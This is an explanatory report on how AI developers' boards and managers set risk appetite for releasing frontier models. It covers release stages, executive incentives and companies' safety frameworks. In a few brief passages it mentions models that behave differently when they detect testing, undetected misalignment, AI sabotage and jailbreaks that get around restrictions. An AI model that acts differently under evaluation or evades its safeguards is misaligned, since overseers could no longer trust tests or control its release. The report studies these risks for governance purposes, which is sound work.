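# Risk appetite at AI developers: how boards and managers decide when to release frontier models

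## What risk appetite is and what a release decision involves

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The term comes from corporate risk management, where banks, hospitals and manufacturers use it when deciding how much risk to accept in return for growth, income or other goals. It also applies to companies that build frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta repeatedly have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to use, sell or give away, and each decision involves accepting some risk. The board of directors, which oversees the company, shares responsibility for these decisions with the chief executive and other senior executives, who run it day to day.

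### Appetite, tolerance, capacity and threshold

The standard definitions of risk appetite are very similar. In *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite*, published by COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing associations, Rittenberg and Martens (2012) define appetite as the amount of risk that an organisation, "on a broad level", will accept "in pursuit of value". Guide 73 (2009), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also includes the type of risk, defining appetite as the "amount and type of risk that an organization is willing to pursue or retain". ISO's 2022 vocabulary, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), uses the same words. The Financial Stability Board, which develops rules for the world's large banks, adds in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) that appetite must lie within the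 institution's risk capacity.

Capacity is the most loss an organisation could bear and still survive. The Financial Stability Board's definition is a little stricter. A bank reaches its capacity when it would breach its capital rules or its duties to depositors and other customers, which may happen well before it fails.

Definitions of risk tolerance differ. Rittenberg and Martens define it as the acceptable variation around one specific objective. ISO defines it as readiness to bear residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. The Financial Stability Board drops the term "for clarity and simplicity" and uses "risk limits" for the shares of the total that a bank allots to its business lines. For release decisions, it is useful to define tolerance as the most risk an organisation will accept of one specific kind, ideally stated as a severity and a probability. For example, Rittenberg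 and Martens describe a company that accepts at most a 25% chance that an investment will cost it more than half its capital.

A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, that triggers action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds by what they measure: estimated risk, the capabilities of a model, or the computing power used to train it.

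The example of a lender shows how risk appetite, tolerance, capacity and thresholds differ. Rittenberg and Martens describe a financial company that wants losses on its loans to stay within 0.25% of the portfolio and expects significant corrective action if they pass 0.28%. Its appetite is for modest credit losses, around 0.25%, in return for interest, and its tolerance for those losses ends at 0.28%. If its capital equals 8% of its loans, its capacity is somewhere below 8%, far above anything it intends to lose. The 0.28% figure is also a threshold, because managers must act when losses pass it, but a threshold can differ from the tolerance limit. A more cautious lender might act at 0.26%, or when local unemployment passes 7%, because it expects defaults to follow. The unemployment trigger measures a warning sign rather than the loss itself, as do most thresholds at AI developers.

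### What the board does and what management does

Management proposes the risk appetite and runs the company within it, while the board approves the appetite and challenges management over it. In the Financial Stability Board's scheme, the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft a risk appetite statement. Once the board approves it, they turn it into limits for each part of the business. Directors monitor risks against those limits, question executives about anything outside them, and obtain an assessment from internal auditors or outsiders. Without that assessment, the board would know mostly what management tells it.

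Board approval of a risk appetite statement can be a formality. The Financial Stability Board observed that directors who approve a statement tend to understand it better than directors who only "receive" or "note" one, and it told bank supervisors to check board minutes for signs that approval was a formality. COSO's wording is looser and has management develop the appetite "with board review and concurrence". GARP, a professional association for risk managers, is looser still and allows either the board or the chief executive to approve the thresholds. If the chief executive approves them, the person who wants to launch a product may also decide how much risk the launch can carry.

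The board of an ordinary company can do more than ask questions, because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Dismissal is a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one product, so a board that wants to delay a launch by a month will normally need some other means. Boards at AI developers differ in what other means they have.

Directors may also fail to notice that they are facing a risk decision. In *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews*, Petro uses examples from health care to argue that the accuracy a company demands of an AI system is a governance choice, even though it looks like a technical setting, and that it has consequences for patients, costs and reputation. Petro wants boards to define their appetite for AI risk explicitly. The advice concerns companies that use AI, but it also applies to those that build it, where engineers choose test scores and cut-offs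 long before a director sees a launch plan.

### The stages of a release

"Release" covers at least five decisions, and they differ in how far a developer can take them back.

The first decision is whether to start a large training run. Koessler and colleagues count this among the few "go/no-go decisions" from which much of the risk could stem. Halting a run loses only time and money, but once a run is complete, the developer has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

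The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), since revised, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that developers appear to have used this way before public release. Internal models often do sensitive work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) highlights "privileged tasks", including AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. The company can switch off an internal model in minutes, but it is harder to undo the code the model wrote or the successor it helped to train. Outsiders see little of this stage, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal obligations begin only when a system is released outside the company.

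A developer may then give access to selected partners, such as researchers or a few trusted customers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that this kind of staged release lets both the developer and those who defend against misuse watch what happens at each step before access widens. Access is also easier to withdraw when the users are few and known.

General release makes the model available to the public or to all paying customers, normally on the developer's own servers. The developer keeps a good deal of control. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. But withdrawing access does not undo harm that users have already done with the model, and it gets harder as customers build on the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues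 (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, note that fixing problems after deployment disrupts operations and that the measures available at that point have limited effect.

Publishing the weights is the one step that nobody can reverse. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Publication also has real benefits, including private use on one's own machines, independent auditing, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few suppliers. How much danger it adds depends partly on what is already available. The risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and tools is called marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a case from August 2025, in which OpenAI tested its open-weight model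 gpt-oss-120b before publication. The model scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. These results give grounds for reassurance, since similar models were already in circulation, and for concern, since they suggest that little now separates open models from closed ones.

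The same evidence can therefore justify one stage of release but not the next. A developer unsure about a model's abilities might reasonably let fifty partners try it, because the developer can monitor their use and withdraw access. The same uncertainty is a much stronger reason not to publish the weights.

### Safety frameworks and the go or no-go decision

Developers publish policies called safety frameworks that set out how they intend to make these decisions. The frameworks specify which capabilities count as dangerous and what must be in place before the company proceeds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include evaluations during training and before and after deployment, some form of internal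 and external oversight, and a procedure for revising the policy.

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place before going further. To write one, a developer works out how a model could contribute to serious harm, for instance by coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that route to harm becomes a realistic danger. Staff and outside testers evaluate the new model with standardised tests and with red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. If the model falls clearly short of the threshold, that danger does not block release. If it reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards such as filters, monitoring or restricted access, and reassesses the residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and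 colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop that ends when the risk is acceptable or the developer halts the deployment. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Test results alone seldom determine whether a company releases a model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards after failing to rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Managers had to decide how to treat an uncertain result, and others with the same results might have waited. Evaluations have also become harder to trust, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. A red team may also find nothing because it had too little time or access.

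The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to allow for such errors, but Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often lack one. They also find that frameworks mostly treat biological, cyber and other dangers one at a time, and rarely explain how to judge the total risk. A model could therefore pass every separate test and still carry more total risk than the board would accept.

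As a rule, nobody outside the company has to check its final judgement before release. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk, and they note that companies often set their tolerances implicitly, through policy and habit.

### Why the AI case is unusual

Ordinary risk management begins with the organisation's own survival, so its terms suit AI developers poorly. A lender loses its own capital when borrowers default, but if someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on people who own no shares in the developer and may live in another country. Koessler and colleagues therefore separate societal risk from business risk. A developer could have ample capacity for business risk, with cash to cover fines and lawsuits, but be unable to compensate for the damage from an epidemic. ISO's definition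 of risk tolerance makes some allowance for the people affected, because it covers the readiness of an "interested party", as well as the organisation, to bear a risk. Its definition of risk appetite mentions only the organisation. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much societal risk is too much, as they already do in aviation.

American aviation rules also set a numerical limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI developer could set a similar limit. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological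 weapon with a model's help. But nobody can estimate such a risk reliably, and for some dangers, such as the loss of human control over an AI system, there is no historical record to estimate from.

They recommend a compromise in which companies state the level of risk they would refuse, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. Stating the level in advance makes it harder for executives to talk themselves into a launch they already want, but a numerical limit gives staff a reason to produce low estimates. The compromise seems right for now, though it has a drawback. "The model can do X" is easier to test than "the risk is below Y", but a company that states only the first has still made a judgement about the second without disclosing it, possibly even to its own board.

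Waiting also carries risk. ISO's vocabulary notes that "taking or not taking an opportunity are both sources of risk", and Rittenberg and Martens describe a defence contractor that staked its existence on a new military vehicle. Its board agreed to the plan after long debate because the alternative was almost certain decline. When an AI developer delays a release, it loses income and other people miss out on benefits. Bengio and colleagues point to uses in health care, scientific research and education. Koessler and colleagues therefore want whoever sets a limit to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of safeguards, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Ziosi and colleagues observe that cost-benefit analysis, the usual tool for such choices, works poorly when uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to measure. Two directors can disagree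 about a launch after seeing the same test results without either having made a mistake.

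## Why boards and managers want different amounts of risk

Economists explain much of the disagreement over risk with agency theory, which studies what happens when one party (the agent) makes decisions on behalf of another (the principal). In a company, managers are the agents, shareholders are the principals, and the board is supposed to monitor the managers for the shareholders. Managers and shareholders stand to gain and lose different things from the same decision. Some of these differences make managers more cautious than shareholders would like, and others make them bolder, so the theory alone does not predict who at an AI developer will want to hold a model back. Nearly all the evidence comes from other industries, mostly from listed American companies.

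### Why managers may be too cautious

A shareholder with stakes in a hundred companies loses little when one of them fails. The chief executive of that company may lose a job, a reputation and most of a personal fortune, and cannot spread that risk across many companies. The executive may therefore turn down a gamble that the shareholders would take.

In *Playing it Safe?*, Gormley and Matsa (2014) tested this idea using laws that many American states adopted in the 1980s. The laws made hostile takeovers harder, which also made it harder to remove a chief executive. Gormley and Matsa compared companies incorporated in those states with companies incorporated elsewhere that had the same industry and headquarters state. Once their jobs were safer, managers took less risk. Share price volatility fell by roughly 5%, cash holdings rose by 13%, and the companies made 27% more acquisitions. Two-thirds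 of the additional acquisitions were in industries new to the buyer. Investors reacted badly to the deals, and the buyers' shares fell by an average of 1.2% relative to what market movements would have predicted.

The extra diversifying deals came only from companies whose managers owned an above-median stake, and the increase was largest under chief executives younger than 55. Both groups of managers had more to lose if the company failed. Share ownership, a standard way to align managers with investors, seems to have made these managers more timid. Critics of research based on these laws argue that other takeover defences and court rulings make the comparison less reliable. Gormley and Matsa got the same results after controlling for other state laws and rulings.

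Surveys also suggest that boards often want more risk than managers do. According to McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk*, researchers showed 1,500 executives from 90 countries a hypothetical investment that was worth making even with a 75% chance of loss, but most would not accept a chance of loss that high. Many non-executive directors told McKinsey that their companies were taking too little risk.

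A chief executive's caution protects the company and the executive's place in it, but may do little for anyone else. Gormley and Matsa, in *Growing out of trouble?*, studied companies whose workers had been handling chemicals that scientists then identified as carcinogens. The companies, especially those with weak balance sheets, tended to respond by buying large, unrelated businesses that generated plenty of cash. Managers seem to have done this mainly because they were personally exposed to their companies' risk. The purchases may have left more money to compensate workers, but they did not make the chemicals less dangerous. An AI executive who fears lawsuits could similarly build up cash or add safer lines of business, and still release the model on schedule.

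### Why managers may be too bold

Boards have long used stock options to counteract managers' caution. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. If that price is $100 and the shares later reach $150, the option is worth $50 to the executive. If the shares fall to $50, the executive does not use it. Because the executive shares in the gains but not the losses, bigger swings in the share price make the option more valuable, even if the price is as likely to fall as to rise.

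Shue and Townsend (2017) explain in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* that options can also discourage risk, because they tie more of an executive's wealth to the share price. An executive who already holds options worth $200m has a lot to lose if the price falls, and may become more careful. *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* (2019) makes a similar point about options that managers accumulate over many years. We therefore need evidence to determine whether options encourage or discourage risk overall.

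Limited liability has a similar effect on the company as a whole. Shareholders can lose their investment, but the company's creditors and victims cannot normally claim the shareholders' houses and savings. This has allowed people to fund risky ventures for centuries without staking everything they own. But once a company has caused more harm than it can pay for, further harm costs its shareholders nothing, even though other people's losses continue to grow.

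### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to release a model (the figures here are invented). If the release goes well, the company earns $10bn and society gains $15bn, including the company's share. With probability *p*, the model instead causes $2tn of harm, of which the company can lose at most $500bn. The executive in charge holds options that will pay $100m if the release goes well and nothing otherwise.

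Society's expected result, in billions of dollars, is 15(1 − *p*) − 2,000*p*, or 15 − 2,015*p*. It breaks even when *p* is 15/2,015, or about 0.74%. Above that, society would be better off without the release. The company's expected result is 10(1 − *p*) − 500*p*, or 10 − 510*p*, so it breaks even at 10/510, or about 1.96%. The executive expects 100(1 − *p*) million dollars, which is positive unless disaster is certain.

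| | Society | Company | Executive with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release goes well | +$15bn | +$10bn | +$100m |
| Release causes harm | −$2tn | −$500bn | $0 |
| Expected result at *p* = 1% | about −$5.2bn | +$4.9bn | +$99m |
| Break-even *p* | about 0.74% | about 1.96% | none |
| Value of cutting *p* from 1% to 0.5% | about $10.1bn | about $2.6bn | $500,000 |

At a 1% risk, the release is bad for society, good for the company and very good for the executive. This can be true even if everyone is honest and estimates the probability correctly. An executive who is cautious about money would still favor release, because releasing the model never leaves the executive poorer than holding it back.

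The last row of the table may matter more in practice, since developers usually decide how much to spend on safeguards before a release that everyone expects. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth about $10.1bn to society, but the company would pay only up to about $2.6bn for it. If the safeguard cost $4bn, the company would not buy it, although society would gain more than twice what it cost. The executive's options would gain only $500,000 in expected value, so a delay that cut the payout by even 1% would cancel that gain.

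The example leaves out much of what an executive could lose in a disaster. Executives care about their reputations, can face criminal charges, and usually own shares as well as options. Most would also be horrified to cause a disaster, which might hurt their own families. If *L* is the executive's total loss in a disaster, in millions of dollars, the break-even becomes 100/(100 + *L*). The executive would share the company's break-even if *L* were $5bn, and society's if it were about $13.3bn. An executive with more than that at stake would be more cautious than society. Few people have that much money to lose, but someone might well put that high a value on not being responsible for thousands of deaths.

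The example also leaves out shareholders' other investments. A pension fund that owns part of the developer probably owns part of most other large companies too, and some of the $2tn would fall on those companies. The fund should therefore want a limit below 1.96%, even for purely financial reasons. A founder whose wealth is nearly all in the developer doesn't have this financial reason to want a lower limit.

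### What option pay does in practice

Many studies have found that companies take more risk when they pay executives in options. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006), in *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, measured how much a chief executive's wealth rises when the company's shares become more volatile, known as vega. Where vega was higher, companies spent more on research and development and less on buildings and equipment, concentrated on fewer businesses and borrowed more. Causation also ran the other way, with riskier choices generally leading companies to give their chief executives higher vega. Coles and colleagues tried to separate the two directions statistically. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourne (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, object that the method relies on the implausible assumption that the riskiness of a company's business environment does not affect which projects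 it chooses.

Gormley and colleagues used the discovery of carcinogens as a natural experiment. When a chemical that workers have already handled turns out to cause cancer, the company faces a risk of large legal bills that it had not planned for when it set its chief executive's pay. The typical potential liability was around 5% of the company's assets. Over the next three years, chief executives with high vega did less to protect their companies, making smaller cuts to borrowing and research and building up less cash. The variance of share returns rose across the exposed companies, and the increase was 50% larger where vega was one standard deviation higher. This is good evidence that pay affects how executives respond to a small chance of a very large loss, which is the kind of risk that matters most at AI developers.

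Shue and Townsend used the timing of option grants to estimate how options affect risk. Some companies fix the value of a chief executive's options for a couple of years and then raise it, and the date of the increase has little to do with what the business needs that year. They estimate that granting 10% more options raised share price volatility by 2.8–4.2%. Most of the increase came from borrowing, and the effect on investment was modest and generally not significant. Extra debt makes a company's shares riskier without making its products more dangerous, so this result is only weak evidence about AI releases. There were some signs of a larger effect in high-tech companies.

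Other evidence suggests that options have less effect on risk. An accounting rule that took effect in December 2005 made options more expensive to report, and American companies sharply reduced them. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, estimate that options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. If options were driving risk, risk should have fallen too, but they found little sign that it did. This evidence is limited because the rule applied to every company at once, which left no comparison group. Shue and Townsend also point out that many companies replaced options with shares that pay out only above a performance target, which work much like options. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* later examined the same rule and concluded that managers did take less risk after losing options if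 nothing else replaced the lost incentive. Overall, options probably do encourage risk, but how much varies greatly with the company and the manager.

The studies closest to the AI case look at what happens after executives take the risk. BYU's *Option-loaded CEOs strike out swinging for the fences* describes a study of 950 companies by Sanders and Hambrick, who compared chief executives' pay over three years with investment in the fourth year and performance in the fifth. Among companies that gave at least half of the chief executive's pay in options, 10.1% had big shareholder losses and 6.8% had big gains. Where options made up 20% of pay or less, big gains were more common than big losses. Sanders and Hambrick suspect that executives with many options choose projects for their best possible outcome and pay too little attention to early signs of failure.

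Wowak, Mannor and Wowak studied harm to customers, using data on 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2011 (Gilroy, 2015, *Throwing caution to the wind*). The sample covered food, drinks and medical devices (NC State ERM Initiative, *Throwing Caution to the Wind*). The higher the share of options in a chief executive's pay over two years, the more likely the company was to recall a product in the following year. The researchers think options lead executives to favour aggressiveness over thoroughness, which makes mistakes in designing, producing and distributing products more likely. The evidence is a correlation, and companies that rush out new products might both pay in options and recall more products without the options causing the recalls. A faulty medical device is still more like an unsafe AI model than a large bank loan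 is, although a developer cannot take back published model weights the way a manufacturer can usually collect faulty products.

Labels on pay packages can mislead directors about an executive's incentives. *Swinging for the Fences*, a study of very large awards to chief executives, includes a 2019 award at Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, with an expected value of $277m and no options. But $121m of it was performance stock with a two-year measurement period. Like an option, that stock pays nothing if results fall short. The remaining $156m was restricted stock, which loses value when the share price falls. A director who wants to know what an executive stands to gain from a launch needs to check the conditions attached to each part, including whether any depend on hitting a date or revenue target that the launch would help to meet.

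### What managers know and how they think about odds

The worked example gives everyone the same value of *p*, but in reality directors depend on managers for it. Managers choose which tests to run, see the results first and talk every day to the engineers who ran them. A director might get a summary a few days before a meeting. If the board's limit is 1% and management reports 0.5%, the directors cannot easily tell whether that is the best estimate, the most convenient of several or a number nobody checked carefully. They do know that the people reporting it want to launch. Middle managers have their own reasons to withhold information. In *Managerial Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Riabacke, 2006), one manager in the Swedish forest industry said that many colleagues feared making decisions that "daddy" might disapprove of.

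Managers often judge risk without estimating probabilities. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared research on managers with the predictions of decision theory and identified three differences. Managers were quite insensitive to probability estimates, their attention to critical performance targets strongly affected their decisions, and they distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. *High Stakes Decision Making* cites an experiment by Huber, Wider and Huber in which only 22% of subjects asked for any information about probabilities before judging risky business decisions. When the researchers gave another group precise probabilities, fewer than 20% used the word "probability" while thinking aloud. According to the publisher of Shapira's book, Shapira's later work found that executives construct scenarios instead of estimating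 odds.

Thinking in scenarios makes it hard to settle a release decision by calculation. In the example, society's limit and the company's differ by only 1.2 percentage points, and managers who think this way would probably not notice the difference. The habit is easier to defend at an AI developer than at an insurer, because no one has a reliable figure for the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. The danger is that managers treat a small chance they cannot measure as if it were zero.

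Unlike gamblers, who accept the odds, managers believe they can improve them with skill and information. All twelve managers Riabacke interviewed thought risk could be managed, though only one tried to calculate it. They ranked collecting more information as their first response to a risky problem, well ahead of avoiding the risk or delaying the decision. AI executives may see their safeguards the same way. A team that has spent months building filters and monitoring has some reason to feel in control, but that feeling does not show whether the filters work.

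Managers who are below target may take more risk or less, depending on whether they could face ruin. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, tested 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. When returns were below target and no loss would be ruinous, 71% preferred to take risks. The researchers then introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, and 64% became risk-averse. A developer that is behind on revenue may therefore accept more risk than one that is comfortably ahead, unless its managers believe the release could destroy the company. This is somewhat reassuring about the worst cases, but managers who fear ruin because of a $500bn loss to the company have the same fear whether the harm to society is $500bn or $2tn.

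### Confidence and founders

People who expect to succeed are more likely to start companies, and those who have taken risks and succeeded are more likely to be running large ones. MacCrimmon and Wehrung (1990), in *Characteristics of Risk Taking Executives*, studied more than 500 senior executives and found that the most successful were the biggest risk-takers. This does not prove that taking risks leads to success, because executives who took similar risks and failed may no longer have been senior enough to study. But it suggests that boards tend to deal with managers whose past risks turned out well.

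Confidence can also make someone accept a large risk without noticing. Kahneman and Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision-makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the record of similar cases, which makes them both too cautious and too optimistic. Managers turn down individual gambles that would be sensible as part of a larger set, yet they believe forecasts based on their own plans. An executive who wants to avoid danger might still approve a dangerous release because they believe that this model, with these safeguards, is different. A board can partly correct for this by asking how often the company's earlier predictions about its models were right.

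The evidence that founders love risk is weaker than their reputation suggests. Brockhaus (1980) concluded that a taste for risk may not distinguish entrepreneurs from managers. In the study of product recalls that Gilroy describes, options had almost no effect on founders who were still chief executives, perhaps because they cared more about protecting the company than about a large payout. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all helped to found their companies, so options may have little effect on them too. Their appetite for risk probably depends more on what they believe about AI. A founder may think that a powerful model will cure diseases, or that a less careful company will otherwise build it first. Either belief can lead the founder to favour a risky release without expecting to earn anything from it, and a board cannot change that by adjusting the founder's pay.

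### Directors with a public mission or no shares

In the standard theory, a good board wants what shareholders want. Some AI developers have deliberately departed from this. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A director who takes that purpose seriously might use society's figures from the worked example. That director would vote against a release with an estimated risk between 0.74% and 1.96%, which a director concerned only with the company's profits would approve on the same estimate.

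A public mission can sometimes justify taking more risk than shareholders would accept. If the model in the example were a medical tool worth $60bn to society, with everything else unchanged, society's break-even risk would rise to 60/2,060, or about 2.9%, while the company's would stay at 1.96%. At a risk of 2.5%, the director with a public mission would want to release the model, but the shareholders would not. Much of the director's decision depends on how they interpret the mission, and phrases such as "benefit humanity" can be interpreted in many ways.

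Directors who own no shares gain nothing financially from a successful launch, which removes one source of bias towards release. But they may take some of the blame if the launch goes wrong, which could make them too quick to refuse. Others may not check management's case at all, because challenging a chief executive takes time and technical knowledge, and a part-time director with no money at stake may find it easier to defer to people who know more.

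Boards can also try to change what managers want, but this is slow. When the carcinogen discoveries raised the risk of a very large loss, boards in the study by Gormley and colleagues quickly made new pay awards less sensitive to the share price and its volatility. But executives still held years of earlier awards, and it took three to five years before their overall incentives changed significantly. New chief executives started with holdings less sensitive to volatility than their predecessors'. The boards seem to have been responding to shareholders, who wanted to invest less once the danger was known, so the result does not show that a board would act as quickly on a danger to outsiders. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in three years, so a board that learns of a serious new risk shortly before a launch cannot rely on a new pay plan to stop it.

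## What developers' published frameworks say about acceptable risk

A board can set a written limit on risk even if it cannot change its executives' incentives before the next launch, and an AI developer's safety framework is the natural place for that limit. A complete statement of risk tolerance would name a harm, give the highest probability of it that the company will accept, and explain what staff must show before a release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks that cover harms and conditions for release, but these frameworks do not give a maximum acceptable probability for the harms.

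### OpenAI and Anthropic

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025 and apparently the latest, covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study for the research group SaferAI. They could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

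Before a release, OpenAI's staff report on the model's capabilities and the planned safeguards, and an internal advisory group assesses the risk that would remain. Safeguards against misuse are meant to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), detect harmful use, and limit some access to vetted users. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical and OpenAI cannot make it safe enough, the company commits to "halt further development".

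OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September) that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes some of the new practice. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. These checks start earlier than a pre-release review, but judging whether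 protections are sufficient still requires someone to decide how much risk may remain.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, explains how its practices fit Californian law and the European code of practice, which requires developers to define acceptable risk. It has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three categories in the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

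Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It concerns the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic sets capability thresholds for four dangers:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19
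- sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily
- automating research in sensitive fields, starting with AI itself

Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This standard uses the word "significantly" rather than a numerical limit. Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee that it will.

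Under the policy's main test, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks that remain after safeguards. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Under the new test, the acceptable risk rises with the expected benefits, as it did for the medical tool in the worked example above. Anthropic itself estimates the risks and benefits of the models it wants to release.

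Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to stating probabilities. Anthropic argues there that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, is "very unlikely", and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Readers can compare these judgements with those in later reports, but Anthropic's policy does not specify how unlikely a catastrophe must be before the company will proceed.

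### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Stelling and colleagues quote the frameworks that the other three companies had in 2025, some of which may have changed since.

Google DeepMind's framework used "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model would pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". The company defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". It declined to set criteria for acceptable misalignment risk because it considered its capability levels for misalignment exploratory. It planned to use safety cases, and it recommended a level of security for each capability level and explained why. It was less firm about safeguards for released models, listing measures that its response "may include".

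Meta was more specific about harms. It listed catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent, including the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network and widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. It also described how each might happen and what abilities a model would need. But a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, so a danger that existing tools already posed might not count. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed. Otherwise it aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels", which it did not define.

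xAI gave the clearest figures, for weapons of mass destruction and for cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Its limit was "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". It set no tolerance for loss of control. If a risk was "material and unjustifiable", xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", which left it free not to. A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues note that the final version, from August 2025, removed them. Grok 4, which xAI had already released, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

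OpenAI's financial threshold for severe harm is at least a hundred times xAI's, but that doesn't mean xAI is more cautious. A severity threshold can't rule out a release without a limit on probability, because almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to a hundred deaths. Two companies could both publish xAI's threshold even if one accepted a one-in-a-million chance of that harm and the other accepted a one-in-a-hundred chance.

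### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the company did not mention the subject, to 100%, with 25% meaning that the company had partially addressed it. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked the results.

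| Company | Governance | Treating risk | Analysing risk | Identifying risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
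| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

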